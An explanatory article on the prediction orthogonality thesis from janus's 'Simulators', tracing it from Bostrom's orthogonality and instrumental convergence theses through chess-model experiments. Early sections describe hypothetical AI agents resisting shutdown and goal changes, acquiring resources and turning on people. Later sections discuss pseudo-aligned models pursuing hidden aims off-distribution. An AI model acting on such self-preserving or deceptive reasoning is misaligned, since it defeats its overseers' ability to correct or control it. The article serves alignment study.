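# The prediction orthogonality thesis

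## The agent picture of AI and the arrival of text predictors, before September 2022

The prediction orthogonality thesis is the claim that a language model, an AI system whose objective is to predict text, can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own abilities. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to bring about a goal. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the thesis in September 2022 in "Simulators", an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, and adapted its name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older thesis about intelligence and goals. Bostrom was writing about machines that nobody had yet built, and the language models that arrived some years later did not much resemble them.

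### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we cannot assume a very intelligent machine would want wise or benevolent things. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. He describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. One such agent is vastly more intelligent than any human and cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Another wants only to calculate the decimals of pi.

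Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", rather than wisdom or responsiveness to moral reasons. He can therefore set aside the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man might still plan flawlessly, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill.

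An obvious objection is that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good, and that these might produce matching motives. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and if he was right, the objection fails. But Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have the motivating beliefs but also have standing desires strong enough to override them, high intelligence might not bring those beliefs at all, or someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire. Bostrom does concede some marginal exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

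The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom says this in a footnote, where he adds that a logically possible combination may still be hard to build. He thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to make than one with human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which one could reject while accepting the thesis. The thesis alone therefore gives no reason to expect any particular machine to have a bad goal, but it does mean that we can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals.

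### One system, one goal

A picture of advanced AI grew up around this thesis. In this picture, the system has a final goal, which its designers gave it or which it picked up by accident, and its behaviour follows from that goal. Greater intelligence makes the system better at achieving its goal but doesn't change the goal. Bostrom, for example, argues that if designers know how to give a superintelligent machine a stable goal, then one can predict that the machine will pursue it, and that a more intelligent machine will pursue it more resourcefully.

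The picture became alarming when Bostrom joined it to his instrumental convergence thesis, which develops earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. The machine that wants decimals of pi, for example, will calculate more of them if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It will also calculate more if it still wants to next year, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. More computing power would let it calculate more digits, and computing power takes matter and energy, so it has a reason to acquire those too. None of this reasoning depends on the goal being pi. Bostrom lists five means that serve nearly any end: self-preservation, the protection of one's goals, better cognition, better technology and the acquisition of resources.

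Even a modest goal may not make an agent safe. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification, and then to check those checks. Each new test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent still has reason to run it if it has no better use for the resources. To these agents, people are a possible threat to their plans and a source of physical material. An agent that had cooperated with people while that served its goal could turn on them once it expected their absence to bring more digits or more certainty about its paperclips.

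If orthogonality holds, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and if convergence also holds, most of the other goals lead to conflict with people over resources and control. Bostrom attaches conditions to convergence. An agent with weak technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. More basically, the argument assumes that the system has a final goal and chooses its actions for their effect on that goal. It does not apply to a machine that doesn't work this way, however capable the machine is.

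Bostrom also considered machines that are less like free-roaming agents. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which restated both theses, sorted advanced AI into four types, which he called castes. *Superintelligence 15*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions, as a pocket calculator does in a very narrow domain. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool, unlike a sovereign, is not directed at goals, and is closer to ordinary software that a person operates. Bostrom saw the types as different approaches to keeping control. He did not think they differed much in what they could ultimately achieve, since each could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle could explain how to carry out a command that a genie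 would carry out itself.

The safer-looking types were not obviously exempt from the agent picture. The same notes reproduce a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, to people who proposed building an oracle with no goals. He argued that good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and that a machine that finds them must decide what to find out and how to think about it. Deciding these things well, he said, is already a kind of planning, and planning needs a goal. The notes list the feasibility of an oracle without goals as a question for further research, and at the time no system existed on which anyone could test it.

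### How a text predictor works

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions.

The measure of improvement is log loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty for that prediction is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Over a training text of N tokens the quantity to reduce is the average penalty,

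L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given the tokens before it". After each batch of text an algorithm changes the parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers L.

A model gets the lowest average log loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies in the training text. Suppose that after a certain phrase the writers of that text put "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61, while one that assigns 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.93. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the spread of what people write, including what they write when they are wrong, lying, or speaking for a character in a novel. It pushes the model towards true or useful continuations only where those are what people wrote.

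The text used in this training is also fixed in advance. The model's predictions are compared with words that somebody has already written, and they don't change which word comes next. The model produces its own text only after training. A user supplies an opening passage, called the prompt. A program then draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. Text made by repeating this step is called a rollout. A conversation with a language model is a rollout in which a person supplies some of the lines.

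GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is a model of this kind with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of comparable design. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. OpenAI's researchers gave it tasks by putting an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters, and took the continuation as its answer. On some tasks it did nearly as well as systems trained specifically for them, and on others it struggled. Human judges had difficulty telling its sample news articles from articles written by people.

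In this form GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that it was trained only to predict text. Companies now usually turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which often uses reinforcement learning (rewarding some outputs over others).

A text predictor's training objective is low log loss, the quantity that training improves, but nothing guarantees that the trained model has prediction as its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem. Training may produce a model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that internal objective agree with the training objective. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that agrees with what the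 programmers want.

For instance, a model trained only on accurate encyclopaedias might learn either to predict what people write or to state what is true, and no test on that text could distinguish the two. Given a page from a forum full of mistakes, the two kinds of model would produce different outputs, and the truth-stating model would turn out not to have been inner-aligned to prediction.

This definition does not apply to a model with no internal objective to compare, and some models may have none. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) notes that training may or may not produce a model that searches in this way. For text predictors, it is therefore convenient to use the term slightly more loosely and call a model inner-aligned if it aims at its training objective or behaves as if it did.

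### The chameleon

*Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, July 2020) gave nine philosophers' first reactions to GPT-3, which had only recently become public. One of them, David Chalmers, thought that GPT-3 showed hints of general intelligence and pointed to a possible "mindless path" towards artificial general intelligence. But it did not look to him much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or to an engine that could drive many agents, and suggested that perhaps we should examine these agents, rather than GPT-3 itself, for agency and consciousness.

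Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a small demonstration of the same point. If the prompt introduces a speaker called Sarah who likes science, the continuation is in Sarah's voice and favourable to science, but if it introduces a Bob who thinks science is all nonsense, the continuation is in Bob's voice and hostile to it. The model's parameters are identical in both cases. Askell explained that many different people had written the training text, and that the model had no single identity or set of beliefs that held from one prompt to the next.

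A text predictor like GPT-3 is hard to place on the goal axis of Bostrom's graph, though it clearly has some of what he calls intelligence, since prediction is the first item in his definition. In the agent picture, a system has a fixed goal, and changing that goal should require rebuilding or retraining the system. But changing one sentence in the prompt was enough to make GPT-3 write as a crank instead of an enthusiast.

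This evidence is not decisive. Chalmers was describing how GPT-3 looked from the outside, and he hedged accordingly. Askell's Sarah and Bob have opinions, but that is much less than pursuing an aim through many steps against resistance, which GPT-3 did poorly. Chalmers's phrase "beyond completing text" is also compatible with the older picture, since one could hold that GPT-3 had a single final goal of completing text well and that Sarah and Bob were means to it. If so, Bostrom's worries about convergence would apply to the model. Sarah's and Bob's lines could not settle the question, because a model with that goal and a model with no goal would write them in the same way.

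A harder case than Sarah's is a user who types the opening of a thriller in which a blackmailer sits down to write to his victim. A capable enough model continues with a letter well designed to get the money. The blackmailer wants the money, but training rewarded only accurate prediction, and the user may only want a thriller. The letter's cunning comes from many people who wrote for their own purposes; Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* quotes a description of GPT-3 as an abstracted representation "of the contents of millions of minds". The agent picture allows one goal per system, but this case has several candidates, not all of which belong to the system. It is therefore unclear whose goals are being expressed when a text predictor writes the words of someone with goals.

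## The thesis and the argument for it in "Simulators", September 2022

In "Simulators", janus distinguishes the model from the characters in the text it produces. A blackmailer in that text wants money, but the model that writes his letter is a different kind of thing, and janus thinks it is a mistake to attribute his goal to the model.

### Simulators and simulacra

"Simulators" compares a language model to the laws of physics, which apply everywhere in the same way and have no aims. Some things that obey those laws, such as animals, have aims, and others, such as rocks, do not. When a student fails an exam, people attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws of physics, even though those laws govern how the student's pen moves. Another student, obeying the same laws, may get full marks.

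Janus proposes describing language models in the same way. The trained model is a simulator, a fixed rule that takes a text and gives probabilities for its next token. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is a character or process that appears in the text when a program applies the rule repeatedly in a rollout. Janus also compares the model to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on the state of their neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid, though the rule doesn't refer to them.

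On this account, the answer to "Is GPT-3 an agent?" depends on whether the question is about the rule or a character. The blackmailer behaves like an agent, but the same rule may also produce a victim with the opposite aim in the same scene, and both disappear if the scene changes. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same two terms but counts the sampling program as part of the simulator. This change is reasonable because the model alone only outputs probabilities, and no character acts until the program samples a token.

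The analogy to physics has limits, as janus acknowledges. A full physical state determines what happens next, or at least the probabilities. A page of text leaves out nearly everything about the person who wrote it, so the model has to fill in the rest using regularities stored in its parameters. Those parameters also hold facts that no law of physics contains, such as who won at Waterloo. We therefore can't say that all the knowledge belongs to the simulated student and none to the model, as we can of a real student and the laws of physics.

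The essay also gives no exact test for whether a text simulates a person or only resembles one. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a simulator as simulating something to an observer if the observer's model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the simulator. Roughly, the causes and effects in the observer's simplified model must also hold in the simulator. A program that replays a stored chess game would not simulate the players, because changing one move would not change the reply.

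### The wording of the thesis

In "Simulators", janus states the thesis that a model whose objective is prediction "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives ...". The degree of optimality, janus adds, is "bounded above but not below by the model's power".

The word "can" makes this a claim about possibility, like Bostrom's, so it implies nothing about which agents a given model will simulate or how often.

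"Any objectives" includes goals that conflict with one another or with the wishes of whoever typed the prompt. Janus points out that a model can also be trained to predict behaviour that is irrational, incoherent or partly random, provided there are examples of it. Bostrom's agent that counts the sand on Boracay is a harder case, since no such agent wrote any of the training text. A model would have to construct such an agent from what people have written about counting, beaches and obsession.

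"Optimality" means how well an agent's actions serve its goal. The upper bound rules out a simulated planner whose plans the model cannot compute. There is no lower bound, because a better predictor can still predict inept people, or things with no goals, such as the weather. Janus does not define "power", and critics later disputed where the upper bound lies.

Both axes of Bostrom's graph describe the same agent, while Janus's thesis involves three quantities: the model's power, the character's skill and the character's goal. The only link between them is that the model's power limits the character's skill. In the theory of simulators, we therefore can't infer a character's goal from the model's training objective, or conclude that the model is incompetent because a character is.

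### A novice and a master

Suppose that in a certain chess position a novice and a master choose their moves with these probabilities:

| | Best move | Blunder | Another move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Master | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A model that predicts the novice correctly has an average log loss of

−(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. A model that predicts master play for the novice has an average loss of

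−(0.2 ln 0.9 + 0.7 ln 0.05 + 0.1 ln 0.05) ≈ 2.42 nats.

Predicting good moves for a bad player triples the model's penalty. The model still needs knowledge of chess to get the lower penalty, because it has to identify which mistake will tempt a novice.

The model usually has to work out who is playing. If the player is equally likely to be either, the best prediction for the first move is the average of the two rows, which gives the blunder a probability of 0.375. Suppose the player then blunders. By Bayes' rule the probability that this is the novice becomes

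(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93.

If the next position offers the same odds, the model should now assign a probability of about 0.25 to the best move and about 0.66 to the blunder. If the player had found the best move instead, the probability of "novice" would have dropped to 0.18. The context has selected the simulacrum without any mention of anyone's strength. In a rollout, the model's own sampled moves also become context, so a chance blunder early on can lead the model to play the rest of the game like a novice.

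Something like this happens in real models. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online games. The records gave the moves but not the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. A simple classifier could still use the larger model's internal activity to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for the same network with random parameters.

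Karvonen then had the model play the chess engine Stockfish, set to a weak level, from positions reached after 20 random moves. The model won 16.7 per cent of these games, and 43.2 per cent when he added a vector representing high skill to its activations. One explanation he suggests is that random moves look like those of weak players, so the model continued the game at that level.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside such a model when it simulates a weaker player. They used Maia-2, which predicts human moves and takes the players' ratings as an input. They selected more than a million positions because raising the rating changes Maia-2's prediction from a blunder to the best move. Classifiers for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the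 rating. By retraining only the last layer, the researchers raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Maia-2 therefore had most of the information for the right move while predicting the wrong one, as one would expect if skill has no lower bound. Jiao and colleagues caution that language models may not work the same way.

Simulating weak players well is still difficult in practice. *Otter* (2026) describes another model of human chess and reports that the model systematically underpredicts blunders, as do all earlier models of this kind. The paper's explanation is that such a model favours the most common move, and any particular blunder is usually rare. Part of the problem may be how people use the predictions. If a player blunders 30 per cent of the time and finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, a program that always picks the likeliest move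 will never blunder, while one that samples from the correct probabilities will blunder as often as the player.

### Three claims under one name

"Simulators" uses the language of orthogonality for three different claims. The first, in the definition, is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal. Just before the definition, janus makes a claim about outcomes, that the model's prediction may favour the simulated agent's interests, oppose them or do neither. A few paragraphs later, janus claims that training does not in general push towards the simulated agent's goal.

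The claim about outcomes depends on the model predicting the whole text, including what happens to the agent. Janus's example is an ambitious villain whose hubris leads him to overlook something. Such villains often fail in stories, so a good predictor will often write this one's downfall, however much he wants to win. In a chess record, the same model predicts both sides' moves.

This claim about outcomes does not follow from the definition. A model might be able to simulate any agent and yet always have it win. Conversely, a model that could write only one kind of hero, who sometimes wins and sometimes loses, would satisfy the claim but not the definition.

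Janus contrasts predictors with the picture of AI systems as agents, in which more training makes a system better at achieving its own goal. Training a predictor lowers its log loss, so a predictor trained on a novice's games learns to reproduce the novice's blunders more accurately. Janus concludes that neither the model nor its characters *necessarily* become better agents as the loss falls.

Better prediction often goes with better performance. Karvonen's larger chess model won 64 per cent of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, while the smaller one, trained on the same games, won 46 per cent. The players in those games had an average rating of 1690, which Karvonen thinks was above what his models could reach. When a model is weaker than the players it predicts, learning to predict them better also means learning to play better. This stops being true when the model is already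 stronger than the player it has to predict.

Janus supports the claim about training by arguing that human text is not well described by a single utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that maximises it takes the action with the highest expected number. The people who wrote the training text seldom acted optimally for their own goals, and their goals differed, so passages argue for conflicting things. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, serve no goal, and learning to predict them improves a model's knowledge of the world without making it pursue anything. When the next token is uncertain, log loss also rewards spreading the probability over several tokens, whereas uncertainty is not supposed to make a utility maximiser act more randomly.

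As janus grants, one can always invent a function that a given behaviour maximises, but such a function would not summarise the text or help explain it. The first three reasons are good grounds for doubting that training on human text instils one of its writers' goals, or a blend of them. The fourth is weaker. An agent that cared only about its log loss would also report 0.7 and 0.3 when those were the true probabilities, because reporting them gives the best expected score. Spread-out predictions are therefore compatible with a utility function over predictive accuracy, and janus needs other arguments against that possibility.

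### From Bostrom's thesis to janus's

Janus calls the thesis a corollary of Bostrom's, given the further assumption that agents can in principle be predicted. Written out with the step that the essay leaves implicit, the argument runs:

1. An agent can have any combination of skill and goal.
2. Agents can in principle be predicted.
3. Sampling from accurate predictions, one step after another, reproduces the behaviour predicted.
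4. Therefore a predictive model can simulate an agent with any combination of skill and goal, up to the limit of its own power.

The first premise is slightly stronger than the claim Bostrom defended, which allowed marginal exceptions. Those exceptions also apply to simulated agents, but they weaken the conclusion only a little.

The second premise is ambiguous. It could mean that for every agent there is some model that predicts it, or that one model could predict every agent. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a version of the first reading and refuted a version of the second. He considered endless sequences of zeros and ones that a computer program can generate. Each has a perfect predictor, which runs the program and reads off the next digit. But for any predictor there is a sequence that it mispredicts at every step, because each digit is the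 opposite of the one it predicts. Predicting with probabilities does not help much, because each digit can instead be whichever one the predictor assigns the lower probability.

A model therefore cannot predict an agent whose goal is to do the opposite of what that model predicts. The thesis can be true only if such an agent exceeds the model's power. Legg showed that the program that defeats a predictor need be only slightly longer than the predictor, so size alone does not settle whether it does. But the program has to run the predictor and then do something more, so a limit on computing time might exclude it. The safe reading of the thesis is that for almost any goal and level of skill, some possible model could simulate the agent, and that a powerful model can simulate a great many such agents.

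A model may fail to make a prediction even when that prediction is possible in principle. The best predictor of human chess moves reported in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) matches the player's actual move 57.1 per cent of the time, up from a previous record of 55.9. This figure is hard to interpret because even a flawless predictor would name the novice's move in the example above only 70 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 42.9 per cent is due to chance and how much a better model could eliminate.

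The training data must also contain the necessary information. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare the data to the view from a set of cameras, where the model can't provide access to anything that could never have come into view. But the information can be indirect. To predict a researcher's results from a note written at the start of a year-long project, a model has to estimate what happened during that year, even if nobody wrote it down. A model can therefore simulate an unfamiliar agent if the agent's behaviour follows from patterns in the data, but not if the agent left no trace and resembles nothing else there.

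Finally, the prompt has to identify the agent. Andreas (2022) studied this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with a toy encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, a third believed another set, B, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, 89 per cent of the output was A-type, although none of the three sets of beliefs could be attributed to the network as a whole.

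A short prompt may not show which type of author wrote it. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, a single statement from A makes an A-type author only twice as likely as one who believes everything. Five such statements make it 32 times as likely. Real language models can also produce text that no coherent author would write. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 model's continuation of a sentence by someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, in which the model adds that she always made it for them in childhood.

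Hubinger and colleagues call the prediction orthogonality thesis "basically right", and take it to mean that people can effectively steer predictors towards different goals. This is a stronger claim than janus's definition, because a model might be able to simulate an agent that no available prompt reliably selects. For instance, typing "New York Times" above an article is weaker evidence of its source than finding it on the newspaper's website, because a parody could open with the same words.

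The third premise is strictly true only if the predictions are exact. Small errors add up in a rollout, and each one becomes part of the context for later predictions. Karvonen's larger model made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move by its fortieth turn in about 8 per cent of games.

### Two footnotes

Janus explains in footnote 11, attached to the word "prediction" in the thesis, that the formulation assumes the model is inner-aligned to the prediction objective.

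Good results on the training text are not enough to show this. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system "pseudo-aligned" if it looks aligned on its training data but is not reliably aligned elsewhere. People use language models outside their training data, since, as janus observes, most prompts that produce coherent behaviour never occurred in the training text. A pseudo-aligned model might predict every thriller in its training data perfectly but, given a new one, write the blackmailer's letter to suit some aim of its own. The thesis would not apply to that model. The assumption rules out such counterexamples, but it also means that the thesis describes an actual model only to the extent that it behaves like a true predictor.

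The twelfth footnote distinguishes the claim about training from shard theory, a research programme on how learning systems acquire values. An August 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, gives the example of a baby whose inborn reward circuitry responds to sugar. The circuitry strengthens whatever computations were active just before the reward, such as those that made the baby reach for red discs that look like lollipops. The adult ends up with many such learned tendencies, or shards, and may value things that have little to do with sugar.

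Shard theory and Janus's claim both describe agents with goals other than the training objective, but for different reasons. According to shard theory, the learner fails to take on the objective that the reward was supposed to teach. Janus's claim concerns an ideal model, for which training has worked perfectly. The blackmailer it simulates still wants money rather than low log loss, because a perfect predictor of thrillers has to be able to write blackmailers.

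## Objections and evidence on how capable a simulated agent can be, from 2023

Under the thesis, a simulated agent can be no more capable than the model that simulates it. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model's capability need not stop at about the level of the people who wrote its training text, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Predicting the factors requires factoring each product, which is harder than multiplying the primes to write the list.

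Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose an author chooses the primes 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051, 83, 97". A model that predicts the line from left to right sees 8051 first and has to factor it. If the model knows only that a two-digit prime comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over all 21 of them, its log loss on "83" is ln 21 ≈ 3.04 nats. A model that can factor has a loss near zero. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, but further improvement would still lower a model's log loss after it had matched the author. The results section of a scientific paper presents the same difficulty, because the researchers wrote it after doing the experiment and the model has to predict it without doing the experiment.

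If a user types "8051," at the end of such a list, a model that can factor will continue with "83, 97". The simulated author then seems to factor numbers at sight, which the real author never did. If the prompt is a schoolchild's attempt at the same problem, the same model should write out slow trial divisions and include mistakes.

Yudkowsky makes this second point with the example of an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors he will make. She can reproduce his errors when she plays him without being error-prone herself, just as a strong chess model can predict a novice's blunders. The example supports janus's claim that a character's skill has no lower bound, although Yudkowsky ends his post by denying that GPTs are simulators.

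### How much the training task proves

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied the next day. He agreed that learning to predict text need not stop at human-level intelligence, but he disputed Yudkowsky's comparison of GPTs with humans. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human, and had inferred that GPTs would probably not think as humans do. Kulveit answered that human brains also learn by predicting their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, the physicists who detected the Higgs boson had to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. In his view, GPTs and humans differ in their data, architecture and resource limits, and we can learn little from the abstract difficulty of the task.

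Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was answering people who think that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote that text. He agreed that the stronger comparison, between the two tasks in principle, would be false.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, showed why a hard task doesn't imply a capable model. His example is a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without any skill. Likewise, in janus's thesis, a simulated agent's capability is limited by the model's actual power, which may be far less than perfect prediction would require.

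Kulveit also thought the actress needed less insight than Yudkowsky suggested. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger will write 52 − 17 = 45. The simplest way to predict that child's answers is to apply the same rule, which doesn't require the ability to subtract correctly. By contrast, a model can learn how often random slips happen, but usually not when. Simulating a weak agent may therefore take very little skill, as with the child, or great skill, as with a tempting chess blunder.

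Christiano also asked whether a model would forecast the end of a news story better by predicting it directly or by predicting what a person would write while thinking the story through. The answer bears on the upper limit of a simulated agent's capability. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning. He expected a sufficiently powerful model to gain almost nothing from copying them, but thought AI would transform the world well before reaching that point. All these arguments concern janus's claim about which agents a predictor can simulate, not janus's claims about outcomes and training.

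### The dispute over the word "simulator"

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticised "Simulators" in January 2024, during the site's review of posts from 2022. A comment on *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes his view that "the core thesis is wrong". Habryka took a simulator to be something that predicts a system by learning how it changes from one moment to the next and then applying those changes step by step. He doubted that GPT-4 worked this way.

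His main example was a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse. If a page gives the hash first and the text second, a model can't predict the text by repeating the writer's steps, because the writer started with the text. Whoever wrote "8051, 83, 97" likewise started with the primes 83 and 97 and multiplied them. To predict such lines, a model has to reverse the hash or factor the number, which the writer never had to do.

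Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, replied that Habryka had missed the point. He agreed that language models are predictors and probably do not step a simulated world forward, and he conceded that janus might have chosen a better word. He thought the important discovery was that training on prediction copies intelligence from data, and that the resulting models fit none of Bostrom's four castes. Another commenter said that the text is what gets stepped forward.

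Habryka answered that on this reading nearly any system that runs in steps is a simulator, including AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The commenter replied that nobody can give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and have it continue like him. This is a real difference, and it arises because AlphaZero did not train on other people's moves.

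A model's training objective reveals little about how the model works internally. The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on spirals in a six-dimensional space, which would be hard to guess from the formula for log loss.

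Janus also later reviewed the essay, calling its content mostly obvious and uncontroversial. Janus said that readers who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it, and still endorsed it, though Janus would have written it differently by then. LessWrong voters ranked it fifteenth of the 161 posts with a positive score, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*.

Habryka's objection defeats the claim that a predictor can simulate any agent, but only if "simulate" refers to a world inside the model. The claim still holds if "simulate" means that the sampled text matches how the agent would behave. Janus's claims about outcomes and training do not depend on how the model produces the text.

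### Characters stronger than the people in the data

Janus cited the Decision Transformer as evidence that a predictor can outdo its training data. The model is trained on records of an agent's attempts at a task, each giving the reward still to come, the situation and the action taken. After training, a user enters a high reward and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. Janus wrote that this method matched the best results in its field even when the training data came from random behaviour.

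A researcher who had run such experiments corrected this in the comments. The original paper used random data only in a toy example. On simulated robots, a Decision Transformer trained on random data performed only about 4 per cent as well as one trained on data that included expert behaviour, probably because random behaviour almost never succeeds at a long task. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a random agent succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. The model then has no successful attempts to learn from, unless it can combine parts of failed attempts into a successful one.

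Commenters on Yudkowsky's post had a similar argument about chess. titotal thought that a model trained on human games would use its power to model Magnus Carlsen's psychology and would still lose badly to a chess engine. Tom Shlomi replied that some records name the winner before the moves, so a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when the prompt says that White wins. That would also require the model to extrapolate, since the winner of a human game usually needed only to beat another human.

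Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a chess model trained without such a label could outplay everyone in its training data. They trained models of 50 million parameters on Lichess games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three levels.

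The result depended on temperature, a setting of the sampling program. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, while at a temperature near 0 the program almost always selects the most likely move. At 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500, but the model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed it.

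Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make a blunder peculiar to that player. A perfect predictor that cannot tell them apart gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. At temperature 1 it plays as well as they do, at 0.5 it finds the best move 57 per cent of the time, and as the temperature approaches 0 that figure approaches 100 per cent. But if all three make the *same* blunder, that blunder has a probability of 0.6, and at temperatures near 0 the predictor almost always chooses it.

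Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low temperature is necessary in their simplest setting, where each of k players is equally likely to have made any given move. The perfect predictor's distribution is then the average of theirs, so its expected reward is also an average:

R(predictor) = (1/k) Σ R(playerᵢ) ≤ max R(playerᵢ).

"Transcendence" suggests that the chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does the same. The paper also cautions that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. A model sampled at low temperature also no longer faithfully simulates any of the players. The experiment shows that a simulated character can outperform the people in the data, but that character is a composite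 produced partly by the sampling program.

In the follow-up paper *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on simulated experts' statements about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to that of the experts.

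Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts whose text it learns from. The first depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 10 per cent in the other's, and each writes nine-tenths of the text about their own field. A perfect predictor is then right 82 per cent of the time in both fields, even at temperature 1, while each expert averages 50 per cent across the two. In the second, the model combines two facts that no single expert knew together.

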